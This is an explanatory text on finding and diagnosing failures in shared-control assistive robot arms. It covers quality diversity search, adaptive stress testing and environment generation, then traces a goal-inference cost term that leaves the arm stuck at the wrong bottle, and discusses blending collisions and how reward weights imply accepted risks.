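Much of this improvement came from the search algorithm rather than the surrogate. Bhatt and colleagues also ran CMA-MAE, a newer quality diversity algorithm, without a surrogate, and it scored 17,972, nearly two-thirds of the way from MAP-Elites to the best result. CMA-MAE moves toward changes that improve the archive instead of changing stored scenarios at random. It also raises the standard for each cell gradually, so it keeps searching for a while in regions where the robot does badly. A tester with a fast simulator could get most of the benefit by switching algorithms. For the bottles, the surrogate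 versions needed more computing time than the simpler methods to reach the same score, and Bhatt and colleagues recommend them only where simulations take a lot of computing time.

The surrogate versions found failures in a corner of the grid where MAP-Elites had found none, with a nearly optimal person and bottles far apart. After the MAP-Elites search alone, a designer might have concluded that this corner was safe, but a part of the grid without failures may be one that the search has not explored well enough. Nikolaidis, who worked on both studies, writes in his later review that there are no time-outs once the bottles are more than a certain distance apart. This is consistent with the earlier results only if that distance is greater than those at which the surrogate versions found failures.

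#### Sharing a workspace

Bhatt and colleagues then studied a task in which a person labels three packages while a robot arm stamps them. The two cannot work on the same package at once, so the robot estimates which package the person is heading for and goes to another. The search varied where the packages lay and measured how long the task took, up to 100 seconds. If the search placed a package off the table or on top of another, a repair program moved the packages as little as possible to make the arrangement valid.

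One feature was the highest probability that the robot ever gave to a wrong package, which made it possible to look for failures in which goal inference worked. In one of these, the probability of a wrong package never rose above 0.3, but the straight path between two parts of the table brought the arm close to its joint limits, and it had to stop and plan again. Bhatt and colleagues also searched for arrangements that worked well. In one of the fastest runs, which took 31 seconds, the robot at one point gave a wrong package a probability of 0.8, but the packages were so close together that the mistake added little time. The accuracy of goal inference is therefore a poor measure of how well the pair did.

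Both surrogate versions clearly beat MAP-Elites when the features were closeness of packages and wrong-package probability, but neither did so by a statistically significant margin when the features were the robot's path length and the waiting time. The searches also exposed mistakes in the simulation, including places that the real arm could reach but the simulated one could not. Bhatt and colleagues traced this difference in reach to small errors in the file that describes the robot's body.

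### Which question each search answers

Random sampling is the right way to measure the robot's average performance, provided the samples follow a realistic model of people and rooms. Uniform draws from a range do not follow such a model, and even a realistic model will rarely produce an unusual failure in a few thousand runs.

Falsification tests whether the robot can fail at all by searching for one input that makes the system break a requirement or perform as badly as possible. Engineers often use CMA-ES for this search. One counterexample is enough to disprove a claim that the robot always arrives in time. In shared control, however, the worst case is often trivial. Fontaine and Nikolaidis give the example of a person who keeps pushing the joystick in the wrong direction, a case that is easy to find but unlikely to happen.

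Quality diversity search shows how failures depend on the features. It suits questions such as how noisy the steering can be, or how close together the bottles can stand, before the robot fails.

Adaptive stress testing, which engineers first used on aircraft collision-avoidance systems, searches for the most likely way a system can fail. It chooses a sequence of disturbances step by step, favouring sequences that end in failure and are probable under a given model of the disturbances. The result helps engineers decide what to repair first, but it depends on how well the model describes real disturbances.

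A related method for assistive robots replaces the probability of a disturbance with a score for how natural a movement looks. He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, trained a simulated patient to make a robot fail at scratching an itch. The patient's training maximised

−R − λ · D

Here R is the robot's reward, and D measures how far the patient's movements depart from a set of reference movements. The weight λ sets the penalty for unnatural movement. When λ is zero, the patient does whatever harms the robot's performance most, and when λ is very high, the patient follows the reference movements almost exactly. Repeating the training with many values of λ gives a curve of the worst failure found at each level of naturalness.

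The robots had succeeded almost every time with the patient they trained with, but the search found many failures among movements that a neural network classified as reference movements between 40 and 80 percent of the time. He et al. then had eight newcomers use the robots in virtual reality, and one of the authors deliberately tried to make the robots collide. At the same level of naturalness, the search found worse failures than any of these people produced. This is good evidence that the search finds worse failures than a short manual test, although a single expert's attempts poorly represent everything that patients might do over years of use.

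### Scenarios from language models and generative models

All of these searches need a person to decide what can vary. A language model could suggest hazards that the tester has not thought of. *ARGOS* (2026), a method for deriving safety requirements for robots, includes a baseline prompt in which a language model plays a safety engineer and describes how a household task could lead to harm. The prompt forbids the model to add objects that the task does not need or to give the robot abilities it lacks. These limits keep the scenario plausible but also rule out the unexpected glass on the table. The output is a few sentences, so a tester still has to turn it into a scenario that a simulator can run.

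Other recent methods connect the model directly to a simulator. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a vision-language model chooses where to deform an object so that a robot can no longer handle it. For grasping, the model's choices led to severe failures in fewer rounds than manual choices did. For opening drawers, manual choices caused almost complete failure immediately, so the model had little to improve on. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) tries to predict how changes in the surroundings will affect a robot without running the robot.

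Nikolaidis describes a way to make the environments more realistic. A generative model learns from layouts that people designed, and the quality diversity search varies the model's inputs instead of placing each object directly. A repair program then fixes layouts that would make the task impossible. He and his colleagues used this method to produce kitchens for a cooking game in which two agents cooperate, including a kitchen with a narrow corridor where one agent blocked the other.

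In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied quality diversity search to robots that run on vision-language-action models. They varied 25 numbers describing object positions, the camera, the lighting and the colours. Three models succeeded in more than 96 percent of ordinary trials, but in only 38 to 55 percent of trials in a sample of the environments the search had selected. Uniform sampling again did badly, this time because most of its environments were so strange that the robot failed every time. For one model, it found no environment in which the robot sometimes succeeded.

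Zhao and colleagues wanted environments with both successful and failed runs because they used the successful runs as training data. Their search gave an environment a failure score of zero if all four test runs failed. This makes sense for training, but a safety tester who copied the rule would discard the most reliable failures. The search also took its features from the network's internal activity, compressed to two numbers, so the tester does not have to choose features. However, a designer cannot read the resulting axes as a distance or an amount of noise.

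None of these methods simulates a person using a joystick. Zhao and colleagues mention a related search that does vary human input, looking for instructions that describe a task correctly but still make the robot fail. For shared control, though, steering is harder to imitate than instructions, and recent generative work has improved the realism of simulated rooms and objects more than that of simulated users.

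### Are the simulated people realistic enough?

A straight line with five sideways shifts is a crude model of a person, so a designer could reasonably doubt that real users would encounter these failures. The simulation did exaggerate them in one respect, because the simulated person pushed more gently near each waypoint, while a real person stuck at the wrong bottle would probably push harder. Fontaine and Nikolaidis found that full joystick input toward the right bottle freed the arm, so a real user could always reach it eventually. But they would have to work against the robot, which is still a failure for someone who needs help because steering is tiring.

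More elaborate models of human behavior have had limited benefit. Bhatt and colleagues let the search vary the person's speed and rationality in the package task and found broadly the same kinds of failure as before. They had limited both values to exclude unrealistically slow or irrational people, so the result gives little information about users whose movements are very slow or irregular.

He and colleagues asked 15 people to compare movements from their search with movements from real users. To these judges, movements with similar naturalness scores looked about equally close to the reference movements, which came from a simulated patient that had learned together with a robot. The judges therefore confirmed that the score measures resemblance to that simulated patient, which may not move like a real one.

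The strongest reply to the objection is that some simulated failures also occur on real robots. Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced some of theirs on a robot arm with a person using the joystick. Bhatt and colleagues recreated four scenarios from the package task, with a person copying the simulated movements while a depth camera tracked their hand. The real robot also failed, so these failures can happen if someone acts as the simulated person did.

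The reproductions were scripted, so they do not show how often people would trigger these failures on their own. Bhatt and colleagues did not run a study with free interaction because observing such rare failures would require a very large number of participants, and because the robot's unexpected behaviour could put them at risk.

How much this matters depends on the failure. A time-out that needs five large steering errors in a particular pattern may never occur in practice. The time-outs with one bottle behind the other only require the user to steer almost straight at the bottle they want, which is what one would expect a user to do. For these, the main unknown is how often bottles stand that way. Fontaine and Nikolaidis propose setting up the objects as in a failure scenario and letting participants steer freely, to see whether they make the same movements.

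## Tracing a failure to its cause: the robot that stops at the wrong bottle

In one of the failures the search found with two bottles, one bottle stands closely behind the other, in line with the arm, and the person wants the far one. They steer almost perfectly, pushing the joystick nearly straight toward it. The arm stops at the near bottle and is still there when the ten seconds run out, although the person has kept pushing toward the far one.

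Fontaine and Nikolaidis had expected bad steering to cause trouble, and they also found a run in which the simulated person strayed far from the straight line and the arm got stuck at the wrong bottle. When they replayed that run with the deviations set to zero, the robot reached the right bottle, which supported bad steering as the explanation. But bad steering does not explain the failure with the bottles in line, where the deviations were already almost zero. They therefore inspected the program's public source code and traced both failures to the cost function, combined with how hard the simulated person was pushing.

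### The cost of being near a bottle

Javdani and colleagues had written the cost function by hand. For a hand at distance d from a target, each time step costs

α, if d > δ

(α/δ) · d, if d ≤ δ

Here α is a fixed cost per step (not the blending weight, which uses the same letter), and δ is the distance within which the hand counts as near the target. The cost stays at α until the hand is within δ, then falls linearly to zero at the target.

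A target is a position from which the hand can grasp the object. One object can have many targets, and Javdani and colleagues show a ball with 16. Fontaine and Nikolaidis gave each bottle only one, on the side facing the robot, so when the bottles stand in line, the near bottle's target lies almost on the straight route to the far one.

Javdani and colleagues had observed that people move quickly and steadily while the hand is far from an object, then slow down to align it. The linear part describes this pattern. Because the robot minimises the same function, the linear part also makes its assistance fade as the hand approaches a probable target, which leaves the person room to adjust the grasp. Javdani and colleagues called the function "by no means the best cost function" and chose it as a baseline because its value function has a simple formula that the robot can evaluate quickly.

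They also described how the linear part affects goal inference. When the hand is far from every target, the probabilities shift according to how much progress the person's input makes toward each one. When the person stays within δ of a target, probability moves to that target automatically, because its cost is lower than all the others. This helps someone lining up a grasp. But a hand can also be near one bottle on its way to another, and the formula treats both situations alike.

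### The arithmetic of a wrong guess

A one-dimensional example shows how strong this effect can be. The example is not from either paper, its numbers are invented, and it ignores the robot's own motion. In it, α is 1, δ is 10 centimetres, and the hand can move at most 1 centimetre per step. The hand is at the near bottle, and the far bottle is 10 centimetres beyond it.

The value function V adds up the cost of moving to a target at top speed. Treating the motion as continuous gives

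V(d) = d²/(2δ), if d ≤ δ

V(d) = (d − δ) + δ/2, if d > δ

For each bottle, the robot then scores the person's push by its log-likelihood:

log-likelihood = V(x) − C(x′) − V(x′)

Here x is the distance to that bottle before the push, x′ is the distance after it, and C is the cost of the step. A lower score means the push would be more wasteful for someone who wanted that bottle.

Suppose the person pushes toward the far bottle at 30 percent of top speed, which moves the hand 0.3 centimetres.

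- For the near bottle, the distance grows from 0 to 0.3. The score is 0 − 0.03 − 0.0045, or about −0.03.
- For the far bottle, the distance shrinks from 10 to 9.7. The score is 5 − 0.97 − 4.7045, or about −0.67.

The near bottle scores 0.64 higher, so its odds grow by a factor of e^0.64, about 1.9, even though the person is pushing directly away from it. If the odds start even and the hand stays in place, five such steps raise the wrong bottle's probability to 96 percent.

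This happens because leaving the near bottle slowly incurs almost no cost under this function. A person who wanted the far bottle would incur almost the full cost of 1 at every step, so moving slowly would look very inefficient. The robot therefore infers that someone moving this slowly has probably arrived.

To reverse the trend, the person has to push at more than about 83 percent of top speed. Even a full push lowers the log-odds of the wrong bottle by only 0.2 per step, so undoing the five gentle steps takes sixteen steps at full push.

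With a constant cost of 1 at every distance, the value function is V(d) = d. The same gentle push now scores −1.3 for the near bottle and −0.7 for the far one, and any push toward the far bottle counts in that bottle's favour. The table shows the factor by which one step multiplies the odds of the wrong bottle.

| Push toward the far bottle | With the linear part | With a constant cost |
|---|---|---|
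| None | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| 30% of top speed | 1.90 | 0.55 |
| 60% | 1.32 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.82 | 0.14 |

With the linear part, letting go of the joystick is the strongest evidence for the near bottle. This makes sense if the person has reached the bottle they want, but a person who wants the far bottle may also let go to rest their hand.

The near bottle's odds also rise before the hand reaches it. While both bottles are well over 10 centimetres away, a push straight ahead makes equal progress toward each, so the odds don't change. Once the hand is 5 centimetres short of the near bottle, a 30 percent push multiplies that bottle's odds by about 1.5, but a full push multiplies them by only 1.05. The robot is therefore reacting mostly to the person's slowness.

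The exact percentages depend on the invented numbers. If the hand covered only half a centimetre per step, the person would have to push at more than 91 percent of top speed. Moving the far bottle to 15 centimetres beyond the near one raises the original threshold to 87 percent, and moving it to 5 centimetres lowers it to 71 percent. In this simplified version, putting the bottles farther apart does not help someone whose hand has to pass the near one. This supports Fontaine and Nikolaidis's suggestion to include the alignment of the bottles as a feature in later searches.

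The constant cost has its own drawback, because someone who wants the near bottle may also nudge the hand 0.3 centimetres forward while lining up the grasp. Their input is identical to that of a person setting off slowly for the far bottle, so the robot would take the nudge as evidence for the far bottle and multiply that bottle's odds by 1.8. Compared with a constant cost, the linear part interprets this ambiguous input better for people who have arrived but worse for people who are passing through.

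### How the arm gets stuck

A wrong estimate alone does not stop the arm, because the person is still pushing the joystick. In the program that Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested, the arm's velocity is the sum of two commands, one from the joystick and one that the robot computes from its probabilities. When the robot assigns a high probability to the near bottle, its command points back toward that bottle and can completely cancel a weak push, such as the one the simulated person gives close to a waypoint.

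The robot does not plan for this standoff. To keep the calculation simple, Javdani and colleagues had the robot compute its future costs as though the person would stop steering and leave it to finish alone. They chose this partly because it doesn't rely on a model of the person's behavior, which could be wrong. But it also leaves the cost of a long struggle out of the calculation.

Once the arm has stopped, its position helps to maintain the error. Counting only the person's inputs as evidence does not fully prevent this, because the formula scores each input from the hand's current position, which the robot helps to determine. In the one-dimensional example, a 30 percent push starts to favour the far bottle once the hand is more than 3.2 centimetres past the near one. If the robot holds the hand closer than that, the same push counts as evidence for the wrong bottle.

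### Testing the explanation

Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested their explanation by removing the linear part of the cost function. The robot then reached the right bottle in both examples, the one with the bottles in line and the one with the noisy steering. This is much stronger evidence than reading the code, which can only suggest a possible cause.

The test covers only two scenarios, so it does not show how many of the other time-outs had the same cause. It also changes two things at once, because the robot uses the same function to infer the goal and to move the arm. The arithmetic suggests that the inference is the cause. A designer could check this by removing the linear part for inference but keeping it for motion.

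In another test, they had the simulated person push as hard as possible toward the far bottle, and the arm came free. This agrees with the example, in which a full push is above the threshold. The push may also have overpowered the robot's command, and we can't tell from the outcome alone which effect mattered more. Either way, the user has to "fight" the robot, as Fontaine and Nikolaidis put it.

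A healthy participant in a laboratory can push a joystick all the way for a few seconds, but someone with weak hands may be unable to. The robot would then interpret their weakness as a wish to stay where they are.

### What users notice

A person at the joystick would struggle to tell what had gone wrong. *Legible Shared Autonomy* makes the general point that the robot does not reveal its estimate of the goal to the user.

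According to *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), this causes trouble even when the estimate is right, because people keep steering when they could let the robot finish. When the estimate is wrong, the arm won't move, and the user may suspect the joystick, a joint limit or their own steering.

Users of newer systems report similar trouble. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) compared several kinds of assistance in a study with 12 people. Some said that SAPS "often resisted their inputs" and that CASPER kept interrupting because it predicted the wrong goal. The study tested a competing method, which 11 of the 12 preferred, so it is not a neutral ranking. The comments also describe only what the robots did, and resistance can come from a wrong estimate of the goal, from a robot that knows the goal but prefers another route, or from a blending weight that gives the person too little control.

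*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) tested visual and spoken feedback about the robot's estimate of the person's goal, with 25 people on two assistive tasks. With feedback, the robot's inferred goal matched the person's intention better, and people had to correct the robot less. Showing the full set of probabilities did not consistently improve on this. A designer tracing a failure should still record all the probabilities, because the record shows when the wrong bottle became the most probable goal and where the hand was at the time.

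### Two safe commands that add up to a collision

The wrong-bottle failure comes from a line of the cost function. In policy blending, an arm can fail even when the person and the robot each choose well by their own standards.

Suppose a post stands between the hand and a single bottle, and the hand has to pass at least 5 centimetres to one side of the post's centre. The robot plans a route 6 centimetres to the left, and the person steers 6 centimetres to the right. Either route is safe. If the robot's share is 0.6, the person's share is 0.4 and neither changes course, the hand passes

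0.6 · 6 − 0.4 · 6 = 1.2 centimetres

to the left of the centre, and it hits the post.

A different weight helps only if it is extreme. In this example, the arm clears the post on the left when the robot's share is above about 92 percent and on the right when it is below about 8 percent. Every share in between ends in a collision. Trautman described this dilemma in general terms. Similar shares produce an unsafe result. If the robot's share is much larger, the robot overrides a safe choice by the person, and if the person's share is much larger, they are steering without help.

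Blending averages the best route from each side. Trautman also proved, more broadly, that if the robot or the model of the person allows for more than one good route, this average is in general not the best compromise between safety, efficiency and agreement with the person, however agreement is defined. He acknowledges an exception when the two best routes lie close together, and blending is optimal if each side has only one good route.

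Trautman instead proposes scoring whole routes by their own quality and by how well they agree with the person's route. In the example, suppose the robot rates the left route at 0.6 and the right one at 0.4. The person is heading right, so the right route keeps its full score. The left route is 12 centimetres away from the person's, and a penalty for disagreement might reduce its score to 0.08. The robot then goes right, although it would have gone left on its own. Trautman ran no experiments, so his paper establishes the flaw in blending more firmly than the practical value of the replacement.

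In the 20,000-scenario comparison by Fontaine and Nikolaidis, blending produced many such collisions and hindsight optimization almost none. They used the timid form of blending. With only one bottle, the robot was always certain of the goal, so its share of control stayed at the cap of 0.6 and goal inference could not cause any failures. In some of blending's collisions, a nearly perfect simulated person steered around one side of the obstacle while the robot steered around the other. These collisions happened even though the program pushed the hand away whenever it touched a sphere drawn around the obstacle. When the bottle was far enough to one side of the obstacle to allow a nearly straight path, the arm collided only if the steering was very noisy.

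The comparison is weaker evidence for hindsight optimization than it looks. Fontaine and Nikolaidis note that, with a single goal, hindsight optimization is identical to blending with full robot control, so the person's steering had no influence on the arm's path. A person cannot push such a robot into a post, but also cannot steer it away from something it has failed to detect. In the wrong-bottle runs, the program added the person's command to the robot's, so the clean record in the obstacle test may not carry over to that version.

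Blending was also slower in the runs without collisions, partly because the program averaged opposing commands into a smaller one. The simulated person also eased off near each waypoint, which slowed the blended motion further, so some of the difference comes from how the person was simulated.

Engineers have known about this problem for years and still use blending. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls blending one of the most widely used methods and attributes the collisions to the shape of the safe region. A point between two safe positions may be unsafe if an obstacle lies between them. *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) blends commands for legged robots but has the robot predict the operator's joystick input before choosing its own command. This should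 make opposite choices less common, although the robot still executes an average of the two commands.

In both the stuck arm and the collision, the person's and the robot's commands partly cancel. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) warns that blending two automatic controllers can cancel their conflicting efforts or bring the system to rest where neither controller intended. At the near bottle, the person's push and the robot's pull cancel along the direction of travel. At the post, the sideways parts of the two commands largely cancel while the forward motion continues. Changing the robot's cost function can fix the first problem by correcting the robot's pull, but it does not reliably fix the second, because the robot's own route was already safe.

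### A diagnostic routine

The general method is to replay the failure, change one component and replay it again. For a shared-control arm, a designer could work through these steps:

1. **Replay the run unchanged.** If the failure does not recur, suspect the simulator. If the robot or the simulated person behaves randomly, run the scenario several times and compare averages.
2. **Record both commands separately**, along with the position of the hand and the probability of each goal. An arm that stands still because two commands cancel looks the same from outside as an arm that has received no command.
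3. **Give the robot the true goal.** This separates errors in goal inference from errors in the robot's motion or in how the program combines the commands.
4. **Change the person's input.** Try a perfectly straight path, then a stronger push along the same path, because direction and force can matter separately.
5. **Let each side steer alone.** If both succeed alone and fail together, the rule for combining them is at fault.
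6. **Change one term of the cost function.** Where the function has two uses, change it for one use at a time.

In the wrong-bottle case, step 3 should point to goal inference, since a robot that knew the goal would have no reason to stay at the near bottle. A designer who stopped there might spend months improving the predictor without noticing that a term meant to help with alignment was producing the wrong predictions. Step 6 finds that term. In the collision case, the robot already knows the goal, so step 3 changes nothing, and step 5 identifies the problem.

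This routine works best with a simulated person who reacts to the position of the hand. Joystick input recorded from a real person soon becomes misleading after a change, because the arm takes a different path and the person would have steered differently. With recordings, it is safer to compute what the changed robot would have done next at each recorded moment, as Javdani and colleagues did for the participant who opposed the robot's assistance. This shows how the robot's next command would differ, but not how the rest of the run would have gone.

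A failure may also persist when the designer changes one component at a time, because two faults are each enough to cause it. A robot could stop at the near bottle because of its cost function and also be unable to reach the far one. Correcting only the cost function would then seem to have no effect on the completion time, although the designer would see in the recorded probabilities that the estimate of the goal had improved. The arm would succeed only after the designer changed both components.

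More often, any of several changes would fix the same failure, and the designer must decide which component to change. In the run with noisy steering, the robot succeeded when the person steered straight and also when the cost function had no linear part. With the bottles in line, a harder push also worked. Asking for straighter steering or a harder push would place the burden on someone who needs the robot because steering is difficult. It is better to change the cost function, but deleting the linear part would also remove the help it gives with alignment, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest less drastic changes.

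## Changing the cost function by hand

Once a designer knows that the cost function caused a failure, they can reshape a term, change its weight, add a term for something the function ignores, or correct how the robot models the person when inferring their goal.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested only one fix for the arm that stops at the wrong bottle. They deleted the linear part of the cost, which also removes the help it gives with alignment. They suggested three milder changes but did not test them: shrinking the region in which the cost falls, penalising overconfidence, and allowing for users who change their minds.

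### Shrinking the region around each bottle

The cost starts to fall at a distance δ from a bottle. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest making δ proportional to the distance between the goals instead of fixing it. In the one-dimensional example with invented numbers, the bottles are 10 centimetres apart, δ is also 10, and top speed is 1 centimetre per step. Setting δ to a quarter of the gap gives 2.5 centimetres. If the hand is at the near bottle and the person pushes s centimetres toward the far one, the log-likelihoods become

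near bottle: −0.4s − 0.2s²

far bottle: s − 1

The far bottle now scores higher once s exceeds about 0.65, so a push counts in its favour above 65 percent of top speed rather than 83. For someone pushing at 30 percent, the wrong bottle now starts gaining probability about 2.5 centimetres before the hand reaches it, instead of 10, and stops 1.1 centimetres after the hand passes it, instead of 3.2.

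This improvement is smaller than it looks. If the odds start even and the person keeps pushing at 30 percent, the robot still assigns the near bottle a probability of 97 percent when the hand gets there. That figure leaves out the effect of the robot's own motion, which makes things worse.

The robot's pull adds to the problem. Suppose the robot is almost certain that the user wants the near bottle. Suppose also that it pulls toward that bottle at top speed from outside δ, and at a speed proportional to its distance from the bottle inside δ. If the user pushes at 30 percent of top speed, the push and pull balance 3 centimetres past the bottle when δ is 10 centimetres, and 0.75 centimetres past it when δ is 2.5 centimetres. At both points, the push still counts as evidence for the wrong bottle, so the arm stays stuck with either δ.

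The proportional rule also gives the least help with alignment when the bottles are closest together, which may be when the person needs it most. It shrinks δ even for bottles standing side by side, where the hand doesn't have to pass one to reach the other. A rule based on whether one bottle lies on the route to another would be more precise but more complicated.

### Giving the joystick more weight

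The cost function in the program has a second part that penalises disagreement with the person's input. In simplified form, the resulting command is

arm = joystick + (robot's pull) / λ

where λ is the weight on disagreement. Doubling λ from 1 to 2 halves the pull. With δ back at 10, a 30 percent push then balances the pull at 6 centimetres past the near bottle instead of 3. Well before that point, the push starts to count as evidence for the far bottle, and the arm comes free.

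The robot still misinterprets the push at first, but it can no longer hold the arm in place. However, the person now gets half as much help everywhere, including on the long reach across the table. People with weak hands are the most likely to get stuck and to feel the loss of that help.

When a cost function has many terms, it may not be obvious which weight to change. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer et al., 2022) proposes a way to find out, in which the agent learns a separate value function for each term of its reward. The method then calculates each term's influence, which is how far the agent's preferred action shifts without that term.

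A term can make up most of the total cost and still have almost no influence on the agent's behavior, because it adds nearly the same amount whatever the agent does. Another term may have little influence only because a heavier one outweighs it, so reducing the heavier term could suddenly make the lighter one important.

A designer who applies this to shared control has to recompute the goal probabilities each time they leave out a term. The linear part of the cost caused problems through its effect on goal inference. If the probabilities were held fixed, the linear part would seem only to make the robot gentler near a bottle.

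### Adding a missing term

The proposal to penalise overconfidence would add a term based on Shannon entropy, which measures how undecided the robot is. With two bottles, the entropy is 1 bit when both are equally likely to be the goal and about 0.24 bits when one has a probability of 96 percent. The new term would raise the cost of actions that leave the robot very sure of one goal.

But high confidence is usually correct and useful, and the arm eventually has to commit to one bottle, so if the weight is too large, the robot will hesitate even when the person's intention is obvious. The term also requires the robot to predict how its actions will affect its own estimate of the goal, which hindsight optimization avoids.

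When a cost function omits an outcome, such as a toppled glass, it is easier to know how to fix it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed the rewards in 19 papers on self-driving cars and developed eight checks for faulty reward functions, including one for missing outcomes. The checks apply equally to cost functions.

The designer can also check whether the function counts any outcome twice. For example, penalties for collisions and for repair costs both include damage to the car. If the robot knocked over a glass on the table, penalties for contact force and for toppled objects would both apply. The robot would then stay farther from glasses than the designer intended with either weight alone.

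Knox and colleagues also advise designers to reward the outcomes they want rather than a particular way of achieving them. At least 13 of the 19 papers did not follow this advice. One team rewarded a simulated racing car for staying near the centre of the track, then reported that it missed the best racing line partly because it always tried to stay there. The linear part of the arm's cost has a similar weakness. It describes how people usually slow down near an object, but slowing down is only a means of getting a good grasp. Knox and colleagues recommend writing such hints separately from the true objective, which would make it easier to test the function without them.

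Even a cost term for the right outcome can have the wrong shape. Suppose a car earns reward in proportion to how much of its route it completes. A car that always stops halfway then scores as well as one that completes half its trips and declines the rest. Likewise, a robot arm that always stops with the spoon halfway to the mouth would score as well as one that delivers every second bite.

### Correcting the model of the person

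The original inference assumes that the person wants the same bottle throughout, so evidence for the wrong one can accumulate without limit. Suppose the robot holds the hand at the near bottle for 50 steps while the person pushes at 30 percent, with δ at 10. If the hand stays there, the person would then have to push fully for 160 steps to undo that evidence.

If the robot assumes a 5 percent chance at every step that the person has switched goals, its confidence in the near bottle levels off at about 94 percent, and eight steps at full push bring it below half. This greatly helps people who can push hard, but someone limited to 30 percent of full push gains almost nothing, because 94 percent is still enough for the robot to pull toward the wrong bottle. The assumption also limits the robot's confidence when it has identified the right bottle, so its help is slightly weaker in ordinary use.

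The designer could instead change what the robot expects from a weak user. The inference treats slow movement as wasteful because it assumes that the person could move the hand at top speed. If this person can reach only 30 percent of that speed, the robot should use the lower limit to calculate the value functions for inference. The same push then multiplies the odds of the wrong bottle by 0.94 instead of 1.90, so it slightly favours the right bottle. The designer would have to measure each user's strength, which may decline during a meal.

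The designer could also use a constant cost for goal inference and keep the linear part for the robot's own motion, so assistance would still fade near a target. But a hand resting at a bottle would no longer count as evidence that the bottle is the goal, and small nudges forward and back would cancel out. The robot's estimate of the goal might therefore remain uncertain while the person lined up a grasp.

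The table compares these changes for a robot that starts out almost certain that the near bottle is the goal. The last column gives the smallest push that eventually frees the arm in this simplified model, as a share of the arm's top speed.

| Change | Effect of one 30% push on the wrong bottle's odds | Push needed to free the arm |
|---|---|---|
| None (δ = 10) | × 1.90 | 31% |
| δ = 2.5 | × 1.75 | 35% |
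| Double weight on the joystick | × 1.90 | 19% |
| Inference adjusted to a user who can push at 30% | × 0.94 | 18% |
| Constant cost for inference only | × 0.55 | any push |

Shrinking δ slightly increases the push needed, because the robot's pull reaches full strength closer to the bottle. The model is crude, and a real arm may behave differently, but the result is a good reason to simulate that repair before relying on it. Using a constant cost for inference looks most promising because it corrects the misinterpretation and keeps some of the robot's help with alignment. However, Fontaine and Nikolaidis did not test it, and the designer would have to maintain two cost functions.

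### Reading a weight as an accepted risk

Every pair of weights implies a trade-off that a designer can calculate before running anything. If the weights are 1 per second and 100 per collision, the robot will accept a collision risk of up to 5 percent to save five seconds, because 0.05 · 100 = 5. Someone who would accept a risk of only 1 in 100,000 for those five seconds needs a collision weight of 500,000.

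Such a heavy weight can stop the robot from moving at all. Suppose the camera image is so poor that the robot's estimate of the collision risk is at least 1 in 10,000 for any movement. Moving then has an expected collision cost of at least 50. If a trial ends after ten seconds, standing still costs only 10, so the robot doesn't move. Lowering the weight would get it moving again, but with a higher risk of collision. A better camera would address the cause, and a hard limit on the robot's motion could prevent some collisions without a weight.

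Knox and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general test. It compares a gamble that may succeed or fail with the safe option of doing nothing, and finds the probability of success p at which the reward function rates the two equally:

G(stay still) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(collision)

Suppose a robot arm's total reward is 20 for serving a meal, −100 for a collision and 0 for staying still. If p is the probability of serving the meal without a collision, serving and staying still have equal expected reward when 20p − 100(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 5/6. Serving therefore has the higher expected reward as long as fewer than one in six attempts ends in a collision. The designer can then ask whether the person being fed would agree with that threshold.

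Knox and colleagues examined ten of the papers on self-driving cars in detail, and nine gave enough information for the calculation. Seven of those nine reward functions gave a higher score to a drive that ended in a crash halfway through than to leaving the car parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable.

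The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, which Knox and colleagues obtained by applying a 37-fold risk to the crash rate for that age group. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing game, so road safety standards don't apply to it. Even so, a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error in the estimate.

Designers may choose a light crash penalty because a car that is still learning crashes often, and a heavy penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. This reason doesn't apply to a robot arm that plans directly from a written cost function, since the arm has no learning period.

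They also suggest expressing every term in money, so the designer doesn't need to invent exchange rates between seconds, collisions and comfort. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a user's time is worth $20 an hour, saving five seconds is worth about 3 cents, which would justify a risk of death of roughly 2 in a billion. Fright or a loss of control is harder to price. Knox and colleagues propose asking what people would pay to avoid such outcomes, but the answers depend partly on how much money people have.

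### Tuning on the failures a search has found

A designer can also run the robot on its known failures with many settings and keep the one that does best. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) did this for a simulated self-driving car. Its program, STRIVE, takes recorded traffic scenes and changes how the other vehicles move until one of them collides with the car. A model trained on real traffic keeps the movements plausible. STRIVE then searches for a way the car could have avoided the collision and discards the scene if it finds none. A search for shared-control failures would benefit from a similar check, since no cost function can make an arm reach a bottle that is out of range.

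The car followed hand-written rules, with adjustable settings such as its maximum speed and the way it estimated the probability of a collision. Rempe and colleagues tried combinations of these settings and kept the one with the fewest collisions. Tuning these settings requires balancing ordinary and dangerous situations, just as tuning the weights of a cost function does. The table gives the share of scenes with a collision, measured on scenes they had not used for tuning.

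| Tuning | Ordinary scenes | Generated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes only | 4.6% | 68.6% |
| Ordinary and generated scenes | 6.0% | 51.4% |
| Separate settings for dangerous situations | 4.6% | 54.3% |

Tuning on both kinds of scene prevented about a quarter of the collisions in the generated scenes but caused more collisions in ordinary traffic. The average impact speed in the generated scenes also rose from 10.5 to 13.9 metres per second, which a count of collisions alone would not show.

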